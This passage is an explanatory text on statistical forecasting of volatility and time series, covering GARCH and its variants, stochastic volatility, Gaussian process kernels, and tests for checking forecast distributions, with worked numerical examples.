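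A common alternative is the Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. Its degrees of freedom set how heavy they are, with lower values giving heavier tails. With 5 degrees of freedom, the 1% quantile is −3.36, but the variance is 5/3 rather than 1. The forecaster has to multiply by √(3/5) to restore unit variance, which gives −2.61 and a VaR of 4.5%. Forgetting to rescale would give 5.7%. With the correct scaling, the two distributions compare as follows:

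| Stated probability | VaR, normal | VaR, Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 5.3% | 7.8% |

At 5%, the Student-t gives the slightly smaller VaR because, with the same variance, it puts more probability in both the centre and the far tails. Agreement at 5% is therefore weak evidence of agreement at 0.1%.

Even with normal z, a GARCH model produces heavy tails over time. The record mixes calm days from narrow normal distributions with turbulent days from wide ones, so it contains more very small and very large returns than a single normal distribution would. Kurtosis measures this. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, while the example with normal z has a long-run kurtosis of 4.4.

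Changing variance accounted for only a small part of the heavy tails in the pound's returns. The raw returns had a kurtosis of 4.81, and the residuals still had a kurtosis of 4.63 after Bollerslev divided them by their estimated volatility. A GARCH model with Student-t innovations, with an estimated 8 or so degrees of freedom, fitted far better than one with normal innovations (the likelihood-ratio statistic was 41.26, against a 5% critical value of about 2.7). It also fitted much better than a Student-t distribution with constant variance, so the data supported both changing variance and heavy-tailed innovations.

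### Forecasting several days ahead

If z is normal, tomorrow's return is normal, but the return two days ahead is not, as it would be in an ARMA model. If the price does not change tomorrow, the variance for the following day will be 2.65. If it moves another 5% in either direction, the variance will be 4.65. The two-day-ahead distribution averages over all such possibilities, so it is a mixture of normal distributions with different variances. Engle notes more generally that each observation is normal given the past, but the observations are not jointly normal.

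The departure from normality is small at first. In the example, the kurtosis is 3.04 for the second day's return and 3.35 for the tenth day's.

Many decisions depend on the total return over several days, which is exactly the sum of the daily returns if they are changes in the logarithm of the price. Because the daily returns are uncorrelated, the variance of their sum is the sum of their expected variances, which is 27.6 for ten days. A normal distribution with that variance would put the ten-day 1% VaR at 12.2%. But the ten-day return has a kurtosis of about 3.5, and an approximate correction for this raises the VaR to about 12.8%.

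Chatfield's warning against multiplying the one-step variance by the horizon also applies to GARCH forecasts. In the example, the correct variance over 250 trading days is 345, but this shortcut gives 730. After a quiet spell, when the next day's variance is 0.5, the shortcut gives too low a figure, 125 instead of 225.

No simple formula gives the quantiles of the multi-day distribution, so forecasters usually simulate it:

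1. Start from tomorrow's variance, 2.92, and draw a random z from the chosen innovation distribution.
2. Multiply z by the volatility to get a return, and use the GARCH equation to find the next day's variance.
3. Repeat until day ten and add up the returns.
4. Generate many such paths. The 1% quantile of their totals, with its sign reversed, is the ten-day VaR.

With 10,000 paths, only about 100 totals lie beyond the 1% quantile, so extreme quantiles need more paths than central ones. The forecaster can use the same paths to estimate other probabilities, such as the chance that the market falls by more than 5% on at least one of the ten days. In filtered historical simulation, the forecaster draws z from the standardised residuals of past days instead of a named distribution. Either way, the simulation is a plug-in forecast unless the forecaster also varies ω, α and β from path to path.

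### Estimating the variance with the wrong error distribution

For normal innovations, the log likelihood is the ARMA formula with a different variance on each day:

log L = −½·Σ [log(2πσ²(t)) + ε(t)²/σ²(t)]

For each trial set of parameters, the software runs the variance equation through the data and adds up the terms.

This formula can find the right variance even if the innovations are not normal. Suppose the true variance on some day is 4 and the trial parameters imply s. The expected value of the bracket is then log(2πs) + 4/s, which is lowest at s = 4. This calculation uses only the variance of the innovation, not the shape of its distribution. Maximising a normal likelihood without assuming that the innovations are normal is called quasi-maximum likelihood. Lee and Hansen (1994), in *Asymptotic Theory for the GARCH(1,1) Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, proved that this method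 is consistent when α + β < 1, meaning that the estimates approach the true values as the sample grows. Their proof does not require z to be normal or independent over time. Francq and Zakoïan (2004), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of pure GARCH and ARMA-GARCH processes*, proved consistency for higher orders and for ARMA models with GARCH innovations.

A GARCH model with the correct variance can still misstate the probability of large losses. Suppose z in the example follows the Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, and a forecaster estimates ω, α and β perfectly but uses normal quantiles. Losses will exceed the stated 1% VaR on 1.5% of days and the stated 0.1% VaR on 0.5% of days, the latter being five times the intended rate. More data will not help, because the error comes from the assumed distribution and not from the estimates.

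Switching to a Student-t likelihood helps if the innovations follow that distribution, but otherwise it can introduce an error that the normal likelihood avoids. Qi, Xiu and Fan (2010), in *Non-Gaussian Quasi Maximum Likelihood Estimation of GARCH Models*, show that a wrong non-normal likelihood generally biases the estimated scale of the volatility. In the notation used here, the bias multiplies ω and α by the same factor but leaves β correct, so every variance forecast is too high or too low by the same proportion. Estimating the degrees of freedom along with the other parameters does not generally remove the bias.

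Estimates from the normal likelihood, however, can be much less precise when the innovations have heavy tails. If the innovations' fourth moment is infinite, the estimates also converge more slowly than usual. Qi and colleagues therefore combine the two likelihoods. They first fit the model with a normal likelihood and use the residuals to estimate the scale error that a heavy-tailed likelihood would introduce. They then refit the model with the heavy-tailed likelihood, correcting for that error.

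All these guarantees concern the shape of the errors and assume that the variance equation is correct. Lee and Hansen call this assumption unsatisfactory because most applied researchers regard GARCH as only an approximation to the true conditional variance.

### Combining GARCH with an ARMA model

An ARMA-GARCH model uses an ARMA equation for the values and a GARCH equation for the variance of its innovations. With the same ARMA coefficients, the point forecast is the same as before. The forecast variance still uses the psi weights, but each squared weight now multiplies the variance expected on its own day:

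V(h) = expected σ²(t+h) + ψ₁²·expected σ²(t+h−1) + … + ψₕ₋₁²·σ²(t+1)

The earlier AR(1) with φ = 0.8 had a two-step variance of 1.64 when the innovation variance was always 1. Suppose the innovations instead follow the GARCH example, and a shock has just raised the next innovation variance to 2.92. The expected innovation variance one step later is 2.88, so the two-step variance is 2.88 + 0.64 × 2.92 = 4.75. The point forecast is the same, but the 95% interval is 70% wider.

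Ordinary least-squares estimates of φ remain consistent even if we ignore the changing variance. But Engle points out that their usual standard errors are wrong when the regression includes past values of the series, as an autoregression does.

### When falls matter more than rises

The basic GARCH equation squares the innovation, so a 5% rise and a 5% fall have the same effect on the variance. But in share markets, volatility tends to increase more after falls than after rises. Economists call this the leverage effect, after the theory that a lower share price raises a company's debt relative to its equity and makes the shares riskier. Catania and Nonejad (2016), in *Density Forecasts and the Leverage Effect*, reject that explanation but treat the pattern as well established.

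The GJR model, named after Glosten, Jagannathan and Runkle, adds an extra response to negative innovations:

σ²(t+1) = ω + (α + γ·1{ε(t) < 0})·ε(t)² + β·σ²(t)

With α = 0.03, γ = 0.10 and the other numbers unchanged, a 5% fall raises the next variance from 1 to 4.17, while a 5% rise raises it to 1.67. The symmetric model's 2.92 is halfway between them. With normal z, the next day's 1% VaR is 4.8% after the fall and 3.0% after the rise. The multi-day distribution also becomes skewed towards losses, even though z is symmetric, because early falls make later returns more variable. *On the Relation Between the Expected Value and the Volatility* (Glosten, Jagannathan and Runkle, 1993) reports an even stronger asymmetry in monthly US share returns, where unexpected gains appeared to lower the next month's volatility.

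Daniel Nelson's exponential GARCH, or EGARCH, of 1991 models the logarithm of the variance:

log σ²(t+1) = ω + α·(|z(t)| − E|z|) + γ·z(t) + β·log σ²(t)

where E|z| is the average absolute value of z. A negative γ produces the leverage effect. The variance is positive whatever the coefficients, and the logarithm is stationary if β lies between −1 and 1. Forecasting several steps ahead is less convenient than in GARCH, because the exponential of an expected log variance is not the expected variance.

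In both GARCH and EGARCH, one extreme return can raise the forecast variance for weeks, even if it was an isolated event. Catania and Nonejad describe a variant by Andrew Harvey that limits this response. It assumes Student-t innovations, under which an extreme return may be a rare draw rather than evidence of higher volatility, and it puts a fixed bound on the effect of a single return on the log variance.

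### Variance with its own source of randomness

In every model so far, the past data and the parameters determine tomorrow's variance exactly. A stochastic volatility model gives the variance its own random shocks. Writing L(t) for the log variance, a basic version is

ε(t) = exp(L(t)/2)·z(t)

L(t+1) = μ + φ·L(t) + s·η(t)

where z and η are standard normal and s sets the size of the volatility shocks. A news event could raise volatility in this model without first causing a large return. In GARCH, the variance can rise only in response to observed returns. To include the leverage effect, the modeller lets z(t) and η(t) be negatively correlated.

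Since L(t) is hidden, even the one-step-ahead return has a mixture distribution. If the forecast of tomorrow's log variance is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, the return has a kurtosis of 3.9, even though z is normal. The added realism makes the likelihood harder to compute. A GARCH likelihood takes one pass through the data, whereas a stochastic volatility likelihood has no closed form and usually requires simulating possible volatility paths. Llorens-Terrazas and Meitz (2026), in *Generative Predictive Distributions for Time Series*, note that exact results for models with such hidden states exist only in special cases.

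GARCH can still be useful when volatility has its own shocks. Nelson showed that a misspecified GARCH model can estimate current volatility more and more accurately as observations become more frequent, under suitable conditions, including that volatility changes smoothly enough between observations. Bollerslev describes this as a result about estimating volatility, but it does not make the GARCH equation correct for forecasting the distribution many days ahead.

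## How does a Gaussian process forecast a time series?

ARMA and GARCH models describe how a series moves from one step to the next, whereas a Gaussian process forecast starts from a rule for the covariance between the values at any two times. It uses this rule to infer unobserved values from observed ones. The observations need not be evenly spaced, and the same calculation can fill a gap in the record or extend it into the future.

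A Gaussian process is a collection of random variables, one for each time t, of which any finite number have a joint normal distribution. A curve f(t) also has one value for each time, so a Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. It is determined by a mean function m(t), which is the expected value at time t before any data arrive, and a kernel k(t, t′), which is the covariance between f(t) and f(t′). Forecasters often subtract an average from the data and set m(t) to zero. The kernel then contains nearly all the model's assumptions, and Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, call it the crucial ingredient. To see what a kernel implies, a modeller can compute the covariances between the curve's values at a few hundred time points, draw a random vector from the normal distribution with those covariances, and plot it as a curve.

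### From the kernel to the forecast

For a time series, the usual model is a regression on time:

y(t) = f(t) + noise

The noise is independent and normal with variance σ², which here means the variance of the observation noise and not of the innovations. Suppose there are n observations, listed in the vector y, and the forecaster wants the value at a new time t\*. K is the n × n matrix of kernel values for every pair of observation times, k\* is the list of n kernel values between t\* and the observation times, and I is the identity matrix. The past and future values are jointly normal, so the predictive distribution is normal too, with

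mean = k\*ᵀ·(K + σ²I)⁻¹·y

variance = k(t\*, t\*) + σ² − k\*ᵀ·(K + σ²I)⁻¹·k\*

In the formula for the mean, k\* gives more weight to observations that are strongly correlated with the target. The inverse matrix adjusts for overlap between observations. Two readings taken a minute apart contain almost the same information about the curve, so they split the weight instead of each counting in full.

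The variance starts with k(t\*, t\*), the uncertainty about the curve before any data, and adds σ² for the noise in the future observation. The last term subtracts the uncertainty removed by the data, which is smaller when the readings are noisier. Kitagawa (2026), in *Gaussian Process Modeling of Time Series*, distinguishes the distribution of the future observation from that of the underlying curve. The curve's variance omits the added σ², so intervals for the curve are too narrow to serve as prediction intervals for the next observation.

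With a single noise-free observation y, taken h steps before the target, and a kernel that depends only on the gap between two times, the formulas reduce to

mean = [k(h)/k(0)]·y

variance = k(0) − k(h)²/k(0)

### The exponential kernel and the AR(1)

The exponential kernel makes the covariance decay at a constant rate as the gap r between two times grows:

k(r) = s²·exp(−r/ℓ)

Here s² is the variance of the curve, and the length scale ℓ sets how far apart two values can be and still be closely related. Suppose s² is 2.78, the latest value is 2, and ℓ is about 4.5 steps, so that exp(−1/ℓ) is 0.8. The forecast one step ahead has mean 0.8 × 2 = 1.60 and variance 2.78 × (1 − 0.64) = 1.00. Two steps ahead, the mean is 1.28 and the variance is 1.64. The earlier AR(1) with φ = 0.8 and an innovation variance of 1 gives the same forecasts.

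The match is exact at every horizon. Kom Samo and Roberts (2015), in *p-Markov Gaussian Processes for Scalable and Expressive Online Bayesian Nonparametric Time Series*, write the exponential kernel's process as a recursion. With a mean of zero and observations one step apart, it is

f(t) = α·f(t−1) + √(s²(1 − α²))·ξ(t)

where α = k(1)/k(0) and ξ(t) is standard normal. In the example, α is 0.8 and s²(1 − α²) is 1. If the forecaster adds the previous observation to the data, the matrix formula gives it a weight of exactly zero, as the AR(1) does.

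*A Tutorial Introduction to Stochastic Differential Equations* (Williams, 2006) points out that this holds only without observation noise. If each reading has noise with variance 1, the latest one measures the curve imperfectly, so older readings also help. With two readings, the next forecast is 0.48 times the latest plus 0.19 times the one before. An AR(1) observed with noise is an ARMA(1,1).

More generally, any stationary ARMA model with normal innovations is a Gaussian process observed at regular times, with the model's autocovariances as the kernel. An ARMA modeller chooses a recursion and derives the covariances from it, while a Gaussian process modeller chooses the covariances directly.

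### A smoother kernel with the same data

Many applications use the squared exponential kernel by default:

k(r) = s²·exp(−r²/(2ℓ²))

Keep s² at 2.78 and set ℓ to 1.5 steps, which again gives a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring values. (The same ℓ means different things in different kernels.) Suppose the last two values were 1 and then 2, without noise. The two kernels forecast as follows:

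| Horizon | Exponential: mean | Exponential: variance | Squared exponential: mean | Squared exponential: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 1.14 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 2.05 | 0.40 | 2.68 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 2.48 | 0.01 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 2.75 | 0.00 | 2.78 |

With the squared exponential kernel, the forecast for the next step is 1.31 times the latest value minus 0.64 times the one before, so it depends on whether the series has been rising or falling. If the series had fallen from 3 to 2 instead of rising from 1 to 2, this forecast would be 0.70, while the exponential kernel's forecast would still be 1.60.

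This difference comes from smoothness. Curves from the exponential kernel are continuous but too jagged to have a slope at any point. Curves from the squared exponential kernel have derivatives of every order, so the curve's direction can be roughly estimated from two neighbouring values. A longer noise-free history reduces the forecast variance further. With a long record, the one-step variance falls to 0.27, about a quarter of the AR(1)'s, although the two models have the same long-run variance and the same correlation between neighbouring values. Rasmussen and Williams cite the statistician Michael Stein's objection that such strong smoothness is unrealistic for many physical processes.

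According to Corani, Benavoli and Zaffalon (2020), in *Time series forecasting with Gaussian Processes needs priors*, the squared exponential kernel doesn't extrapolate more than about one length scale beyond the data before the forecast reverts to the prior mean. This is a rule of thumb, since the correlation with the latest value falls gradually, from 0.61 after one length scale to 0.14 after two and 0.01 after three. From then on, the forecast is the prior distribution with mean m(t) and variance s², plus any noise. If a company's sales had grown for ten years and the forecaster had set the prior mean to the average over those years, the forecast would fall back to that average.

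### What other kernels imply beyond the data

Stein recommended the Matérn family, which has a parameter ν for smoothness. At ν = 1/2 it is the exponential kernel, and as ν grows it approaches the squared exponential. The kernel with ν = 3/2 gives curves with a slope but no second derivative:

k(r) = s²·(1 + √3·r/ℓ)·exp(−√3·r/ℓ)

With ν = 5/2, the curves also have a second derivative. Rasmussen and Williams doubt that finite, noisy data can distinguish between values of ν of 7/2 or more.

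All these kernels are stationary, and their forecasts return to the prior mean. The linear kernel is not stationary:

k(t, t′) = a² + b²·t·t′

The non-stationary linear kernel, a² + b²tt′, produces straight lines with prior variance a² for the intercept and b² for the slope. Its forecast is therefore the same as that of a Bayesian linear regression on time. Another non-stationary kernel, min(t, t′), produces the Wiener process, the continuous-time version of the random walk.

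The periodic kernel represents a pattern with period p that repeats exactly:

k(r) = s²·exp(−2·sin²(πr/p)/ℓ²)

The periodic kernel places times on a circle that takes one period to go round, then applies the squared exponential kernel to the straight-line distance between points. With a period of one year, every 1 January lands on the same point. Values on two such dates fifty years apart therefore have a correlation of 1, so the kernel makes the seasonal pattern as certain in fifty years as it is next year.

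Wilson and Adams (2013), in *Gaussian Process Kernels for Pattern Discovery and Extrapolation*, proposed the spectral mixture kernel so that the data could determine the cycles. Any stationary kernel corresponds to a spectral density, which describes how much of the variance comes from slow movements and how much from fast ones. They model this density as a mixture of normal curves, and the resulting kernel is a sum of fading cycles:

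k(r) = Σ w_q·exp(−r²/(2ℓ_q²))·cos(2πr/p_q)

Component q has variance w_q and period p_q, and its cycles stay correlated over gaps of roughly ℓ_q. A narrow peak in the spectral density corresponds to a long ℓ_q, so the model projects that cycle far ahead. With enough components, the sum can approximate any stationary kernel arbitrarily closely. It can also produce negative covariances, which let the model predict a trough half a period after a peak.

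| Kernel | Typical curves | Forecast far beyond the data |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, Matérn, squared exponential | From jagged to very smooth | Returns to the prior mean, with variance s² |
| Wiener | Random walk | Stays at the last level, with variance growing in proportion to the horizon |
| Linear | Straight line | Continues the line, with variance growing as the square of the distance |
| Periodic | Exact repetition | Repeats the pattern for ever, with no growth in variance |
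| Spectral mixture | Cycles that gradually lose their rhythm | Continues the cycles, then returns to the prior mean |

### Adding and multiplying kernels

The sum of two kernels is also a kernel. It describes the covariance of a curve made by adding two independent curves, such as a trend and a seasonal pattern. The forecaster can forecast each part separately by using only that part's covariances in k\*, and the mean forecasts of the parts add up to the mean forecast of the whole series.

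The product of two kernels is also a kernel. Multiplying a periodic kernel by a squared exponential one lets the seasonal pattern change slowly. If the squared exponential has a length scale of three years, this January's seasonal value has a correlation of 0.95 with next January's, 0.25 with the January value five years later and almost none with the one ten years later.

Rasmussen and Williams used both operations to model monthly carbon dioxide concentrations at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, and the documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, reproduces their kernel. It is a sum of four parts:

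- a squared exponential trend with a standard deviation of 66 parts per million and a length scale of 67 years
- a seasonal pattern with a standard deviation of 2.4, whose shape changes over a length scale of 90 years
- irregularities with a standard deviation of 0.66 that last about a year, from a kernel that mixes many length scales
- noise, some of it correlated over a month or two

The irregularities affect the forecast for about a year, and the seasonal pattern affects it for decades. The trend lasts longer, but it also comes from a stationary kernel, so the forecast returns to the prior mean several centuries ahead.

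Wilson and Adams used the same series to test whether a spectral mixture kernel could find these patterns without a person specifying them. They fitted it to the first 200 months and forecast the next 301, about 25 years. The fitted kernel used seven of its ten initial components, including one for a sharp yearly cycle, and its 95% intervals contained the measurements throughout. Squared exponential, Matérn, rational quadratic and periodic kernels, each used alone, matched it almost exactly over the first 200 months but could not extrapolate the pattern over the long range. A close fit to past data was therefore a poor guide to which kernel would forecast well. However, the test used a single, unusually regular series, and a less regular one would be harder to forecast.

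Other researchers automate the choice by combining standard kernels. Corani and colleagues model every series with the same sum of a periodic kernel, a linear kernel, a squared exponential kernel and two spectral mixture components. Fitting gives an unneeded part a tiny variance or a very long length scale, which effectively removes it. In *Probabilistic Seasonality*, Saad and Walker (2026) search over sums and products of four basic kernels and compute each combination's probability given the data. Their forecast averages over the plausible combinations.

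### Fitting the hyperparameters

The usual way to set the hyperparameters (s², ℓ, p, σ² and so on) is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability density of the observed data after averaging over all the curves that the kernel allows. Its logarithm has a closed form:

log p(y) = −½·yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½·log|K + σ²I| − (n/2)·log 2π

Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, interprets the first term as the fit to the data and the second as a penalty for complexity. The determinant in the second term is large when the kernel allows a wide range of data sets, so a very flexible kernel has to fit the data much better than a less flexible one to achieve a higher marginal likelihood.

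*Regression*, another chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's book, uses a small simulation to show how the length scale affects the noise estimate. The data came from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. With the length scale fixed at 0.3, the best-fitting noise level was 0.00005, because a rapidly varying curve could pass through every point. With the length scale fixed at 3, the noise estimate rose to 0.89, and the model treated most of the variation as noise around a slowly varying curve. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true values than for either of these fits.

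Williams, in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, writes the log likelihood as a sum with one term per observation. This shows that maximising the likelihood minimises the total one-step log score, as in an ARMA model. But for a Gaussian process, the total also includes the first few forecasts, which are made with almost no data.

Hyperparameters that fit the observed points best may still predict other points badly. Kitagawa took 200 measurements of a ship's rolling motion, fitted a squared exponential kernel to some of them and predicted the rest. With 70 training points, the joint log density of the held-out values was 58.8, and the best achievable with that kernel was 69.3. With 50 training points, the log density was −98.8, against a best of 58.9. Kitagawa found the better settings by using the held-out values, which a forecaster would not have. The held-out points lay between the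 training points, and predicting such points is normally easier than forecasting. Corani and colleagues use prior distributions to keep the hyperparameters within a plausible range.

A Gaussian process normally gives a plug-in forecast, as ARMA and GARCH do. The alternative, averaging over many plausible sets of hyperparameters by simulation, takes longer.

### The cost of long series

The forecast and the likelihood both require calculations with an n × n matrix. The standard method takes about n³/6 operations, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long. Fitting repeats the calculation for each trial set of hyperparameters. Ten years of hourly data would need a matrix of 7.7 billion entries, or about 61 gigabytes in double precision.

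For some kernels, a state-space form gives exactly the same answer with far less computation. The state is a short list of numbers that contains everything about the past that matters for the future. With the exponential kernel, it is just the current value of the curve, as the AR(1) recursion shows. The Kalman filter, a standard algorithm, updates the mean and variance of the state after each noisy observation and then discards the observation. Each update takes the same amount of computation, so the total grows in proportion to n. The filter can also handle unevenly spaced observations, because the AR(1) coefficient for a gap of length r is exp(−r/ℓ).

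A smoother curve needs a larger state, because its current value does not show whether it is rising or falling. Kom Samo and Roberts prove that if a differentiable stationary process has only its current value as its state, it can differ from its mean only by a constant. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, the value and slope are enough. With ν = 5/2, the state also includes the second derivative. No finite number of derivatives is enough for the squared exponential kernel, so its finite state-space forms are approximations.

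The Matérn kernels with ν = 1/2, 3/2, 5/2 and so on correspond to autoregressions in continuous time. Only the first exactly matches an ordinary discrete-time autoregression. Williams notes that a continuous-time AR(2) sampled at regular intervals generally follows an ARMA model rather than an AR(2).

### In what sense is it nonparametric?

Kitagawa and *Regression* both call Gaussian processes nonparametric, which is correct for the curve f. A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel is equivalent to a linear regression with infinitely many terms, and its fitted curve is a weighted sum of kernel functions, one centred on each of the n observations. The curve can therefore become more detailed as data accumulate.

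The forecast distribution is still parametric, because the kernel family, its few hyperparameters and the normal noise fix its form. Within the observed period, plentiful data can outweigh a poor choice of kernel. After the last observation there are no data to correct it, so the kernel determines whether the forecast continues a trend, repeats a cycle or returns to the mean. Saad and Walker's search covers a much larger family of kernels, but they are all built from four basic kernels, and the noise is still normal.

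The model also still assumes linear dependence, even though f is flexible. The curve can be a nonlinear function of time, but the predictive mean is a weighted sum of the past observations, with weights that depend only on the times and the hyperparameters. If a river responds to rain only once the soil is saturated, a Gaussian process over time therefore has the same limitation as an ARMA model. The modeller could capture the threshold by using past values or rainfall as the inputs instead of time. Kitagawa describes a related model in which a Gaussian process represents the unknown rule that takes the system from one state to the next. Forecasting with it requires simulation.

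### A variance that ignores the observed values

The formula for the predictive variance contains the observation times, through K and k\*, but not the observed values y. Given the hyperparameters, a forecaster could therefore calculate the width of tomorrow's interval before taking today's reading. In the exponential example, the one-step variance is 1.00 whether the latest value is 2 or 20. It rises to 1.64 if the latest reading is missing, because the most recent information is then two steps old. *Regression* attributes the absence of y to a property of the normal distribution: when variables are jointly normal, learning the value of one changes the expected value of another, but the other's remaining variance does not depend on that value.

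This suits a sensor network, where uncertainty comes mainly from gaps in time or space, but it is a serious weakness for share returns. In the earlier GARCH example, a 5% fall raised the next day's volatility from 1% to 1.71%, which widened the 95% interval from about ±2.0% to ±3.3%. If a forecaster instead models the returns as a Gaussian process with a constant variance of 1 and no autocorrelation, the interval stays at about ±2.0% after the fall.

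Refitting the hyperparameters helps very little. If 1,000 daily returns, measured in percent, have an average square of 1, replacing one ordinary day with a 5% fall raises the estimated volatility only from 1% to about 1.01%, and the increase applies equally to calm days years earlier.

Changing the model can make the variance respond to observed values. If the inputs are past values instead of times, an unprecedented value lies far from the training data and widens the next forecast. But this widening reflects uncertainty about the curve in an unfamiliar region, and it shrinks once similar values have occurred a few times. In the stochastic volatility model described earlier, the log variance is itself a Gaussian process, an AR(1) with normal shocks. The returns are therefore not jointly normal, so the exact formulas for the predictive mean and variance do not apply.

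## Which assumptions can the data check, and which can they not?

A forecaster can check an assumption against data only if its failure would leave a pattern in the record and the record is long enough to distinguish that pattern from chance. Most checks are hypothesis tests. The forecaster computes a statistic whose distribution is known if the assumption holds, and rejects the assumption if the statistic exceeds a critical value, usually set so that a true assumption is rejected 5% of the time. The power of a test is the probability of rejecting a false assumption. When power is low, most wrong models pass, so a pass is weak evidence that the model is right.

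### Dependence and changing variance

If an ARMA model captures all the linear dependence in a series, its innovations have no autocorrelation. The Ljung-Box statistic, which Bollerslev applied to the pound's returns, combines the first m sample autocorrelations:

Q = n(n + 2)·Σ rₖ²/(n − k), summed over lags k = 1 to m

Here n is the number of observations and rₖ is the autocorrelation at lag k. For independent data, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of m squared independent standard normal variables. Fitting an ARMA(p,q) removes some of the autocorrelation from the residuals, so the forecaster uses m − p − q degrees of freedom instead, which lowers the critical value. With ten lags and an ARMA(1,1), the 5% critical value falls from 18.3 to 15.5.

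The number of lags tested, m, affects the test's power. In a series of 100 observations, an autocorrelation of 0.2 at lag 1 adds 4.1 to Q. If m is 1, this exceeds the critical value of 3.8 and the test rejects. If m is 10, the other nine lags add about 9 by chance, and the total of 13 is well below the critical value of 18.3. But a ten-lag test can miss the autocorrelation in a monthly model's residuals if it occurs only at lag 12.

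Zero autocorrelation at every lag rules out only linear dependence, so the Ljung-Box test can miss a threshold like the one in the river example. A forecaster who suspects a threshold can add one to the model and test whether the fit improves.

Engle's test for changing variance checks for autocorrelation in the squared residuals. The forecaster regresses each squared residual on a constant and the previous m squared residuals, then multiplies the regression's R² (the share of variation it explains) by the number of observations. If the variance is constant, the result approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. With 1,000 observations and five lags, an R² of 2% gives 20, which exceeds the 5% critical value of 11.1. Squaring removes the signs, so the test cannot show whether falls raise the variance more than rises do. To check a fitted GARCH model, forecasters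 look for remaining autocorrelation in the squared residuals divided by their fitted variances, ε(t)²/σ²(t).

### The shape of the errors

The Jarque-Bera test compares the skewness S and kurtosis K of the residuals with the normal values of 0 and 3:

JB = (n/6)·[S² + (K − 3)²/4]

For normal data, JB approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the 5% critical value is 6.0. The pound's standardised residuals had a kurtosis of 4.63, which by itself gives a statistic of 138 over 1,245 days. The same kurtosis in a sample of 50 would give only 5.5.

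A quantile plot shows where the residuals depart from the assumed distribution. The forecaster sorts the residuals and plots each one against the value expected for its rank under that distribution. If the assumption holds, the points lie close to a straight line. If the residuals have heavier tails than the assumed distribution, the lowest points fall below the line and the highest rise above it. The ends of the plot matter most for risk forecasts, but they are also the noisiest because each contains only a few observations.

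*A diagnostic m-test for distributional specification of parametric conditional heteroscedasticity models* (Lejeune, 2009) explains that tests of kurtosis often fail for Student-t innovations. The usual test of a fourth moment requires a finite eighth moment. A Student-t distribution has finite moments only of orders below its degrees of freedom, which are typically estimated at between 4 and 8 for financial returns. Lejeune instead tests the moments of the probability integral transform (PIT), which are always finite because the PIT lies between 0 and 1. If the model is right, the PIT has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, whatever the assumed distribution.

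### Testing the whole distribution

The PIT can also test a forecast whose distribution changes every day. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998) proved in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* that if every one-step forecast is the correct distribution given the past, the PIT values are independent and uniform.

Their simulation shows why both properties matter. They generated 8,000 returns from a GARCH(1,1) with Student-t innovations, fitted models to the first half and forecast the second. One forecaster used the long-run distribution of returns as its forecast every day. Its PIT histogram was almost perfectly flat, but the squared deviations of the PIT from its mean were autocorrelated, because extreme values clustered in turbulent periods. The PIT values of a GARCH model with normal innovations showed no remaining sign of changing variance, but their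 histogram had a hump in the middle and a slight peak at each end. The GARCH model with Student-t innovations passed both checks.

A PIT histogram with a central hump and a peak at each end usually means that the forecast variance is about right but the tails are too thin. A plain U shape or a single hump suggests that the forecast has the wrong width. If the innovations follow a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and the forecast is normal with the correct variance, 58% of PIT values fall between 0.25 and 0.75, instead of 50%, and 3% fall below 0.01 or above 0.99, instead of 2%. Such differences are hard to see in a short record. With 250 outcomes and ten bins, each bin should hold about 25 values, but chance alone often produces counts anywhere from 16 to 34.

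For horizons beyond one step, even correct forecasts produce dependent PIT values, because successive errors share innovations. Diebold and colleagues suggest splitting the values from h-step forecasts into h series. With two-step forecasts of daily data, the forecaster would test the odd and even days separately.

Berkowitz (1999), in *Evaluating the Forecasts of Risk Models*, turned the PIT check into a formal test for smaller samples. The forecaster converts each PIT value p(t) into w(t) = Φ⁻¹(p(t)), which should be standard normal and independent over time. The next step is to fit an AR(1) to w with a free mean μ, innovation variance σ² and coefficient ρ, and compare its likelihood with that of the correct values:

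LR = 2·[log L(μ̂, σ̂², ρ̂) − log L(0, 1, 0)]

If the forecasts are right, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the critical value is 7.8. In one simulation with 250 observations, volatility changed over time but the forecasting model held it constant. Berkowitz's test rejected that model about 46% of the time, while tests that only counted losses beyond the 99% VaR rejected it 6% or 7% of the time.

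The test checks only the mean, variance and first-order autocorrelation of w, so it can miss both heavy tails and changing variance. De Raaij and Raunig (2002), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with an Application to Stock Market Returns*, simulated a GARCH process with Student-t innovations and tested two wrong forecasts. With α = 0.06, β = 0.90 and 1,500 observations, the tests rejected them at these rates:

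| Wrong forecast | Berkowitz | Joint test including autocorrelation of squares | Jarque-Bera |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH with normal innovations | 1.7% | 3.9% | 100% |
| Normal with constant variance | 5.6% | 89.0% | 100% |

A correct forecast would fail each test about 5% of the time, so Berkowitz's test was almost useless for detecting these two errors. The function *BerkowitzTest* (Ghalanos) therefore also reports a Jarque-Bera statistic.

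### Validating a kernel

A Gaussian process forecast includes the correlations between errors at different times, and separate checks of each interval ignore them. Suppose two errors each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Errors of +1 and +1 are unremarkable. Errors of +1 and −1 are very unlikely, although each is only one standard deviation from zero. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

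D = (y − μ)ᵀ·C⁻¹·(y − μ)

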